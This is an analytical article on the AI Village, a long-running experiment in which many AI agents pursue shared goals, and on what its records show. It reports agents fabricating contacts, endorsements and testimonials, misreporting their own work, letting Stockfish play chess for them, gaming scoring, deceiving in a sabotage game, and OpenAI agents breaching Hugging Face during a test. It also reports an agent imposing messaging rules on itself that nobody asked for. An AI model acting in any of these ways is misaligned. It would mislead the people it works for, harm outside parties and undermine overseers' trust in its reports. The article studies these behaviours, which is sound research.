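Agents forget things this way. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that leaves its Twitter account out of a note and never tweets again. An agent may recover what it forgot if another agent reminds it or if it comes across its old work on GitHub. It can also ask a question about a range of dates, which a separate AI answers after reading the full transcript of that period, but this helps only if the agent realises something is missing. Kozobarich followed the Village's daily runs as an outside observer, and *What To Expect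 When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same loop and 40-action limit. Kozobarich found that the agents keep exhaustive records but seldom go back to them.

### Goals and rooms

The staff set a goal by posting a message in the chat, and they repeat it in every agent's prompt. In 2025 a goal lasted between one and four weeks. By June 2026 there was usually a new one each Monday. In October 2025 the staff told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could and to work on nothing else until the next goal, unless they eradicated poverty first. AI Digest has kept that message on its site. Other goals have included building personal websites, debating in teams, taking personality tests and playing chess against each other. Every few weeks the agents choose their own goal.

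After the opening message, the staff mostly leave the agents alone, sending perhaps one to four more messages a week. They intervene when the scaffold breaks or when agents are confused about something nobody has explained to them. If the agents misread a goal, the staff sometimes correct them and sometimes wait to see what the agents do.

As the number of agents grew, AI Digest split the chat into two rooms. The #best room has the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and the #rest room has all the others. This lets the newest models work without distraction from weaker ones, and lets the staff compare how the two groups handle the same goal.

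### Growth and cost

The table's figures up to June 2026 come from Binksmith and from Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. Those for August come from Kozobarich. The last column is the number of agents multiplied by the hours they run.

| Period | Agents | Hours a day | Agent-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
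| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 40 to 50 |
| June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | Over 60 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 |

According to AI Digest's timeline, the Village began running three hours a day on July 18, 2025, and four hours a day on October 22. In June 2026 Binksmith still spoke of an eight-hour day as being in the future, so the running time doubled within about two months. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which AI Digest's team wrote after OpenAI's August 26 report, each of the 27 agents ran on a different model. A side Village had 11 agents and was open to humans.

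The number of agents rises because AI Digest adds each new frontier model from a leading company and seldom removes an old one. Some agents leave when their developers shut down the model. A few left because they performed poorly or hindered the other agents. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, never learned to use the tools and lasted about ten weeks. The staff removed OpenAI's o3 after it spent months spreading false information to the others.

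In June 2026 the Village cost about $10,000 a month for AI models and infrastructure, excluding staff. AI Digest does not appear to have published a newer figure, but the cost has very probably risen. The August schedule has about 3.6 times as many agent-hours as June's, so at the same hourly cost it would come to about $36,000 a month, not counting the side Village. The true figure could be well above or below that, because models differ greatly in price and older ones tend to get cheaper.

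### When viewers could join in

At first, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Some viewers helped the agents when they got stuck. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented an email address for a donor it wanted to thank, a human had to explain that debugging would not get the message delivered. Others asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, maths tutoring in Spanish or a video game, and the agents usually did what they asked. One visitor prompted the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography, and AI Digest introduced chat moderation sooner than it had planned.

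AI Digest later closed the chat to see what the agents would do unaided. Sage's accounts differ on when this happened. Binksmith says viewers could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky says the chat closed midway through a merchandise contest, which ran from June 26 to mid-July, and describes July to September as a period without humans in the chat.

The discrepancy affects how much credit the agents deserve for what they did that summer. Whichever date is right, viewers could use the chat throughout the first fundraiser and the park event in spring, but not from September on. The merchandise contest is less clear. Tekofsky lists its sales among the results the agents achieved with the chat closed, but according to the same article, the chat was open for part of the contest. After the chat closed, people could still email the agents, buy from them or subscribe to what they wrote.

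### What the agents did in 2025

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. They searched the web, wrote documents comparing the options and chose Helen Keller International, which works to prevent blindness and malnutrition. Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* that after about a week they had set up a donation page and raised $300. By the end, after about 60 hours of running time, they had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for a second charity, the Malaria Consortium.

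Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents contributed much less. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff never worked out. The agents put o1 in charge of Reddit, where it tried to build a reputation by commenting until the site suspended it for being a bot. The agents spent much of their time on progress trackers and reports, and the staff had to urge them to do something else.

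For their second goal, the agents decided to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. This took about a month, and they spent part of that time on a contact list that did not exist. In June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for a performance of *Resonance*, the agents' interactive science-fiction story. Tekofsky thinks it was probably the first event that AI had organised.

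In the merchandise contest, each agent opened its own online shop and competed to make the most profit. Claude Opus 4 made $126, against about $40 for its rivals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. Its notes made the problem worse because they recorded each failure as a fault in the website, which led it to attribute later misclicks to the website too. According to the timeline, the agents discovered after the contest that their T-shirts came in only one size each, because they had misunderstood the supplier's website. A Claude model writes the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

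September's goal was harder, and the agents failed at it. They had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects, and chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. According to the timeline, their plan needed 126 responses and they got 39. That shortfall would have weakened the results, but the lack of a control condition was a worse fault. To learn whether personality affects trust, an experimenter has to show different people different personalities, or show some of them none, and compare the answers. The agents had planned different conditions but never implemented them, so more responses would not have answered their question. The staff also had to stop them from misleading participants, apparently by accident, about payment and approval by an ethics board.

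Later in the year the agents wrote newsletters on Substack. The most popular, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. It had 106 by the time of Tekofsky's review in February 2026, so it had nearly stopped growing after the goal ended. The agents' customers and readers were often the Village's viewers, an audience that a stranger starting a newsletter would not have had.

### The second fundraiser

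In April 2026, a year after the launch, AI Digest repeated the first goal with newer models. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders as their charity. On the Village's anniversary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal in the Effective Altruism Forum's section for bots. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported there on Day 371 (April 7) that the agents had raised $115 from three supporters. The final total was $510, about a quarter of what the first group had raised.

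In 2025 most of the money had come from people who were following the agents' progress. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall mainly to these viewers losing interest. The chat was closed, so they could no longer talk to the agents or help them. An AI fundraiser was also less novel by then, as many people were using agents at work.

The agents addressed most of their appeals to other AIs. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village on social networks made for agents, and they kept using those networks. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds of followers in 2025, GPT-5.4 got barely ten.

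Kozobarich also noticed that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. They worried that nobody would trust a campaign run by AI, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". They also had to follow rules against contacting strangers, which AI Digest introduced after the first fundraiser.

The totals mainly reflect how many people were watching and willing to give, which changed along with the models, so they don't suggest that the 2026 agents were weaker. With sums this small, one generous donor could also have reversed the result. The 2026 agents built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and newer models had already outdone older ones on goals that depended less on an audience. In a chess tournament in late 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8.

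The agents are partly to blame, however. Nobody told them to appeal to an audience that mostly had no money, and a competent human fundraiser would have seen the problem within a day. They had become much better at making things, but not much better at choosing what to make. To find out whether they had improved as fundraisers, AI Digest would have to run old and new models at the same time, under the same rules and with audiences of the same size.

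### Goals since then

Later goals in 2026 relied less on the public. In one, the agents had to decide on a leader's character and values and fine-tune a model to fit. GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7, then among the most advanced models, immediately agreed to it and expanded it. Tekofsky's July post on the AI Village blog is subtitled "A barking simpleton".

Over the summer AI Digest also gave every agent something to maximise, and many of them spent time working out how to adjust the scoring. According to AI Digest, during another goal that year agents achieved perfect scores in four text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company, and compiled an encyclopedia of 800 proverbs that pairs Chinese sayings with English counterparts. The agents' own statistics about their work were wildly inconsistent. Staff can easily check a game's built-in score, but with 27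 agents working eight hours a day, they can't check most of what the agents say they have done.

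## What the AI Village shows and how far its results generalise

The Village's best-documented findings are about agents making false statements. The chat, the agents' notes and their screenshots are all on record, so staff and viewers could trace several of these to their source.

### The contact list

While the agents were planning their park event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. All the other agents accepted the claim, and Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours as a result.

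The list may have begun as a placeholder. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3, starting with an empty memory, got stuck trying to open a Twitter account and made up a username and password. If o3's next note includes the username but doesn't mention that it is invented, o3 can no longer tell it from a real one. The staff compared models and found that o3 often did this and that no other agent had the habit. *ZifaMem* (2026) found a similar problem in a memory system for AI companions, where turning dialogue into stored facts can remove the sign that a statement was fiction.

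The false belief spread because agents seldom challenge each other. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of one agent, shows that Gemini agreed to 96% of 450 requests from other agents, and that they agreed to 97% of its 155 requests. An agent that agrees to nearly every request is unlikely to ask to see the list, though agreeing to a request is different from believing a claim.

The agents sometimes caught a falsehood when the evidence was easy to find. o3 once announced that it had won a public vote on whether it should keep leading the event, without checking the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3.

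Agents sometimes gave up correct beliefs despite the evidence, though. In a game in March 2026, agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. According to Kozobarich, another agent produced the logged message, but some agents couldn't find it, and the one that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a LessWrong post about one day in November 2025, describes a Claude Opus agent that misread a page on Substack and decided it had only imagined replying to a reader.

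Kozobarich attributes this to agents treating agreement as evidence. She cites an experiment outside the Village in which agents heard others argue for false claims about checkable facts and later adopted those claims as memories. The experiment makes it less likely that the contact list was a quirk of o3 and the agents working with it.

### Unsolicited email

In autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Some pitched a benefits eligibility checker to charities, and others pitched a word game to journalists and podcast hosts. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

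Heifer International was the only charity to reply about the benefits tool, and it turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". They saved the claim in their memories for use in later emails. Claude Opus 4.1 soon exaggerated it, writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although Heifer had sent that model a rejection too. The model's memory contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement.

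No such misunderstanding affected the emails about the word game, but after the first five or ten, most of them made false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added testimonials from invented teachers. Sonnet 4.5's misreading therefore can't be the whole explanation. The agents may have made up users and endorsements because promotional emails usually include them.

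GPT-5 also invented endorsements in its seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were accurate. Seven emails each are too few to rank the models by honesty. The AI Village blog called Gemini the most honest agent so far, but by August 2026 the staff were describing Gemini models as prone to making up data.

Accurate emails could also be unwelcome. When the staff asked for acts of kindness over the 2025 holidays, the agents sent thank-you messages that some recipients considered spam. The programmer Simon Willison published a message that Claude Opus 4.5 had sent to Rob Pike, a computer scientist who helped create the UTF-8 text encoding. It praised his work at length and disclosed that the sender was an AI system.

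The staff first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Binksmith describes an approval step that the staff added later. Before contacting a stranger or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text. The staff approve the request only if the message would substantially benefit the recipient. Agents had often overestimated that benefit or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

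The rule depends partly on the agents' obedience, because an agent whose message is refused is told not to send it but keeps its email account. Some newer models have gone further than the rule requires. Over the summer of 2026, one GPT-5.6 agent filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AIs.

### Cheating and stated intent

In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves, so the results are a poor measure of how well those agents play chess. The results do show that some agents will let a stronger program play for them if nobody stops them. According to the staff, only the Claude agents refused to use Stockfish.

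Intent to deceive is harder to establish. In November 2025 the AI Village blog reported that the staff had not seen an agent state an intention to lie in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and then lie. The staff then searched more thoroughly, reviewing 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries. In February 2026 Tekofsky reported 64 cases, or about six per 10,000 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

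This rate includes a falsehood only if the agent first wrote that it intended to make something up, so it does not measure how often agents say false things. The staff found no such statement behind the Claude agents' emails. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented figures for the word game's popularity, its reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Hundreds of such emails would not raise the count of 64. Many of the 109,000 summaries accompany clicks and other steps at which an agent has nothing to report, so the share of reports that involve deliberate fabrication is probably higher than six in 10,000.

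The summaries may also misrepresent the reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspected in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that a smaller model was rewriting Gemini's thoughts before viewers saw them. In one displayed thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro called two rivals "smug bastards" while congratulating the successful agents in the chat. The resentment could have come from Gemini or from the model summarising its thoughts. A summary could also leave out an intention to deceive.

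Tests in which researchers know the right answer provide better evidence of how common fabrication is. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools, missing files or requests they could only partly fulfil. All 11 engaged in deception. They often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. The Village's unusual setup is therefore unlikely to explain the fabrications seen there, although these tests deliberately created conditions that encourage fabrication.

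The sabotage game tested how well agents deceive when told to. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fooled the others, each on its second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Sonnet 4.6 refused.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its memory

During the 2025 merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro habitually recorded its own misclicks as website faults, which led it to believe it was trapped. It published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", and the staff stepped in to repair its computer and talk to it. Later, according to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it led the other agents in a week of debugging that documented 26 supposed bugs. Binksmith told the agents that most of the problems were their own mistakes. Gemini accepted this and recorded the episode in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation", but during a later chess tournament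 it again reported "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew.

The belief affected other agents too. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude agents stop trying tasks they could have done, because Gemini had persuaded them that the environment was broken.

Kozobarich attributes this kind of error partly to how agents shorten their memories. Within a session, an agent can compare what it thinks happened with its log. After several rounds of notes, only the conclusion is left, without the reasoning or doubts behind it. An agent that was unsure whether it had hit a button may later read only that the button does not work. It then expects the next failure to be a bug as well, and writes that down.

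*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured how much information a model can lose when software compresses its context. On average, compression destroyed 60% of the facts and 54% of a project's constraints, and the model used reasonable defaults instead, without any sign of an error. The percentages may not apply to the Village, where agents choose what to keep and usually add to their notes instead of rewriting them, but the lack of warning fits Kozobarich's account.

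By June 2026 Gemini was writing about a "hostile, intelligent adversary" operating through its computer. On June 22 the staff asked every other agent to help, and let them control Gemini's machine remotely. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, describes two simple tests, in which Gemini fetched a web page and simulated installing a program. Both worked, so Gemini formally withdrew its theory.

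AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that nine minutes after the intervention started, Gemini concluded that everything worked. A week later the correction was still in its memory, but Gemini was no better at its tasks and now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an enemy. By November, according to its AI-written profile, the retraction had not lasted and Gemini was still blaming its tools before checking them. Some of its computer problems were real, which would have made the habit harder to break.

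The case shows that correcting a memory can remove a particular false belief without removing the habit that produced it. It doesn't show how much of the habit came from memory. Gemini 3 Pro, which had its own notes, also described its environment as hostile. That suggests a tendency it shares with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could also have picked up the idea in the chat. Sage could separate these explanations by starting several fresh copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving the old notes to half of them and keeping them all apart.

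### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) gives outside investigators' estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. After OpenAI published its report in August, the Village's staff argued that many of the dynamics could have been predicted from their own observations.

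They pointed to several parallels. In both settings, some agents appointed themselves leaders, and groups of agents drifted from the assigned goal to one of their own. Agents also left notes for others, thought about how to game the scoring and accepted instructions without good reason. A few refused to go along. But the two settings also differed in ways that matter for the comparison.

| | AI Village | OpenAI's test |
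|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27, each a different model | About 1,200 copies of two models |
| Communication | A group chat | None intended |
| Internet access | Yes | None intended |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Always on | Sometimes off |
| Way to ask staff for help | An email address in every prompt | None offered |

The parallels in how the agents organised are weaker than they look. Village agents have a chat for working together, so it isn't surprising that they choose leaders and divide up tasks. OpenAI's agents organised even though their setup was meant to keep them apart. The Village could not have given advance warning of that, because its agents have no need to cooperate secretly.

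The staff also acknowledged that they had not seen some of the most worrying behaviour. Village agents had not turned to desperate measures when given goals the staff considered impossible, such as reducing global poverty as much as they could, and the staff had not seen them abandon their goals for the good of the group. The staff hypothesise that the agents stay calmer because nobody rewards or selects them for succeeding. That is plausible, but the safeguards, the help address or the open internet access could also explain the difference.

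The other difficulty is hindsight, since the staff acknowledged that they had picked observations to match the incident. With more than a year of records from dozens of agents, they could probably find a match for almost any incident. A dated forecast from before July would have been much stronger evidence, and Sage makes software for recording such forecasts. The Village gave good reason to expect that agents would organise themselves and pass ideas around, but much less reason to expect an attack.

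MINT Research reports that AI agents analysing the incident's transcripts repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The same failures could affect the Village's own reviews, and anyone who uses AI to search its archive has to allow for them.

### Is it worth the money?

Kokotajlo got his figure of $4 million a year by supposing that AI safety funders spend about $100 million a year and should put 4% of it into the Village. His case was that a row of pictures made from the same prompt by successive versions of the image generator Midjourney conveys progress better than benchmark scores do, and that the Village could do the same for agents. He expected to learn about as much from it over the next few years as from METR. He also saw risks, including that it might help AI companies find and fix their models' weaknesses, and that people might find the agents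 too adorable to worry about.

Several commenters on LessWrong disagreed. One would rather have paid for benchmarks that measure whether models are honest and safe. Another thought AI already had plenty of hype, and that anyone who wanted to slow its development should fund advocacy directly. A third worried that people who saw agents getting lost in Google Docs would conclude that agents were useless.

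Some also feared that AI companies would train their models to do well in the Village. That seems unlikely for most of its goals, because a good training target needs to be easy to repeat and score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists the Village among tests that give agents long, messy, real-world tasks. Such tests are hard to reproduce and need people to judge the results, which makes the Village hard to train against but also weak as a measurement.

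Joel Becker supported the Village for its scientific potential but thought it was not yet doing science well. In a comment on AI Digest's 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, he said it was unclear what to learn from the Village because he didn't know how far to trust its elicitation (how fully the setup brings out what a model can do) and because "the effective sample size is tiny".

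The sample is small even though the agents have run for thousands of hours. The Village usually runs one copy of each model, with one memory, in a chat shared with other agents. When every agent loses eight hours to the same imaginary list, that counts as one observation. Tekofsky accepts this in her 2025 review, where she calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and warns that another run might go quite differently. She also notes that weak agents can hold back strong ones, and that working with a mouse and screen puts some models at a disadvantage.

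The review still states that Claude agents led on nearly every goal. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Tekofsky, explain that such rankings are unreliable because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do. The review's claim that models from late 2025 outperformed those from early 2025 is better supported, because it draws on many goals and scores on benchmarks outside the Village rose over the same period.

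Sage's main reply on elicitation is the four-month comparison of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds, which showed no major difference. That answers part of Becker's objection, but only for one model and one alternative scaffold. The staff have also given old Village goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that one agent is typically about as effective as the whole Village. If this holds up, the Village is better suited to studying how agents influence one another than to showing what a team of them can achieve.

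### Opening the records

Sage's most useful reply to the critics may be its data. In June 2026 it opened the Village's records to researchers, who must apply for access and may not train AI on them without written permission. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots. It also has a dated log of changes to the scaffold, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new prompt for a change in the agents themselves. AI Digest warns researchers to check what agents say against the screenshots. The release leaves out the raw records of what each model received, including the exact prompts, though AI Digest may share these with vetted researchers.

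The grants of $1,000 to $6,000 are meant to get people to use this material. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* already lists guest studies, including one on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of "compounding misalignment". No independent research paper based on the dataset appears to have come out yet, so most published findings still come from Sage or from people who follow the Village closely.

Old transcripts can show how often something happened, but testing whether it would happen again takes new runs. A research stream on the AI Village at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lets participants with approved projects use the Village's setup and computing budget. The Village's costs in June 2026 work out at roughly $8 per agent per hour. At that rate, running ten fresh copies of one model on the same goal for 20 hours each would cost about $1,600, though the newest models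 would probably cost more.
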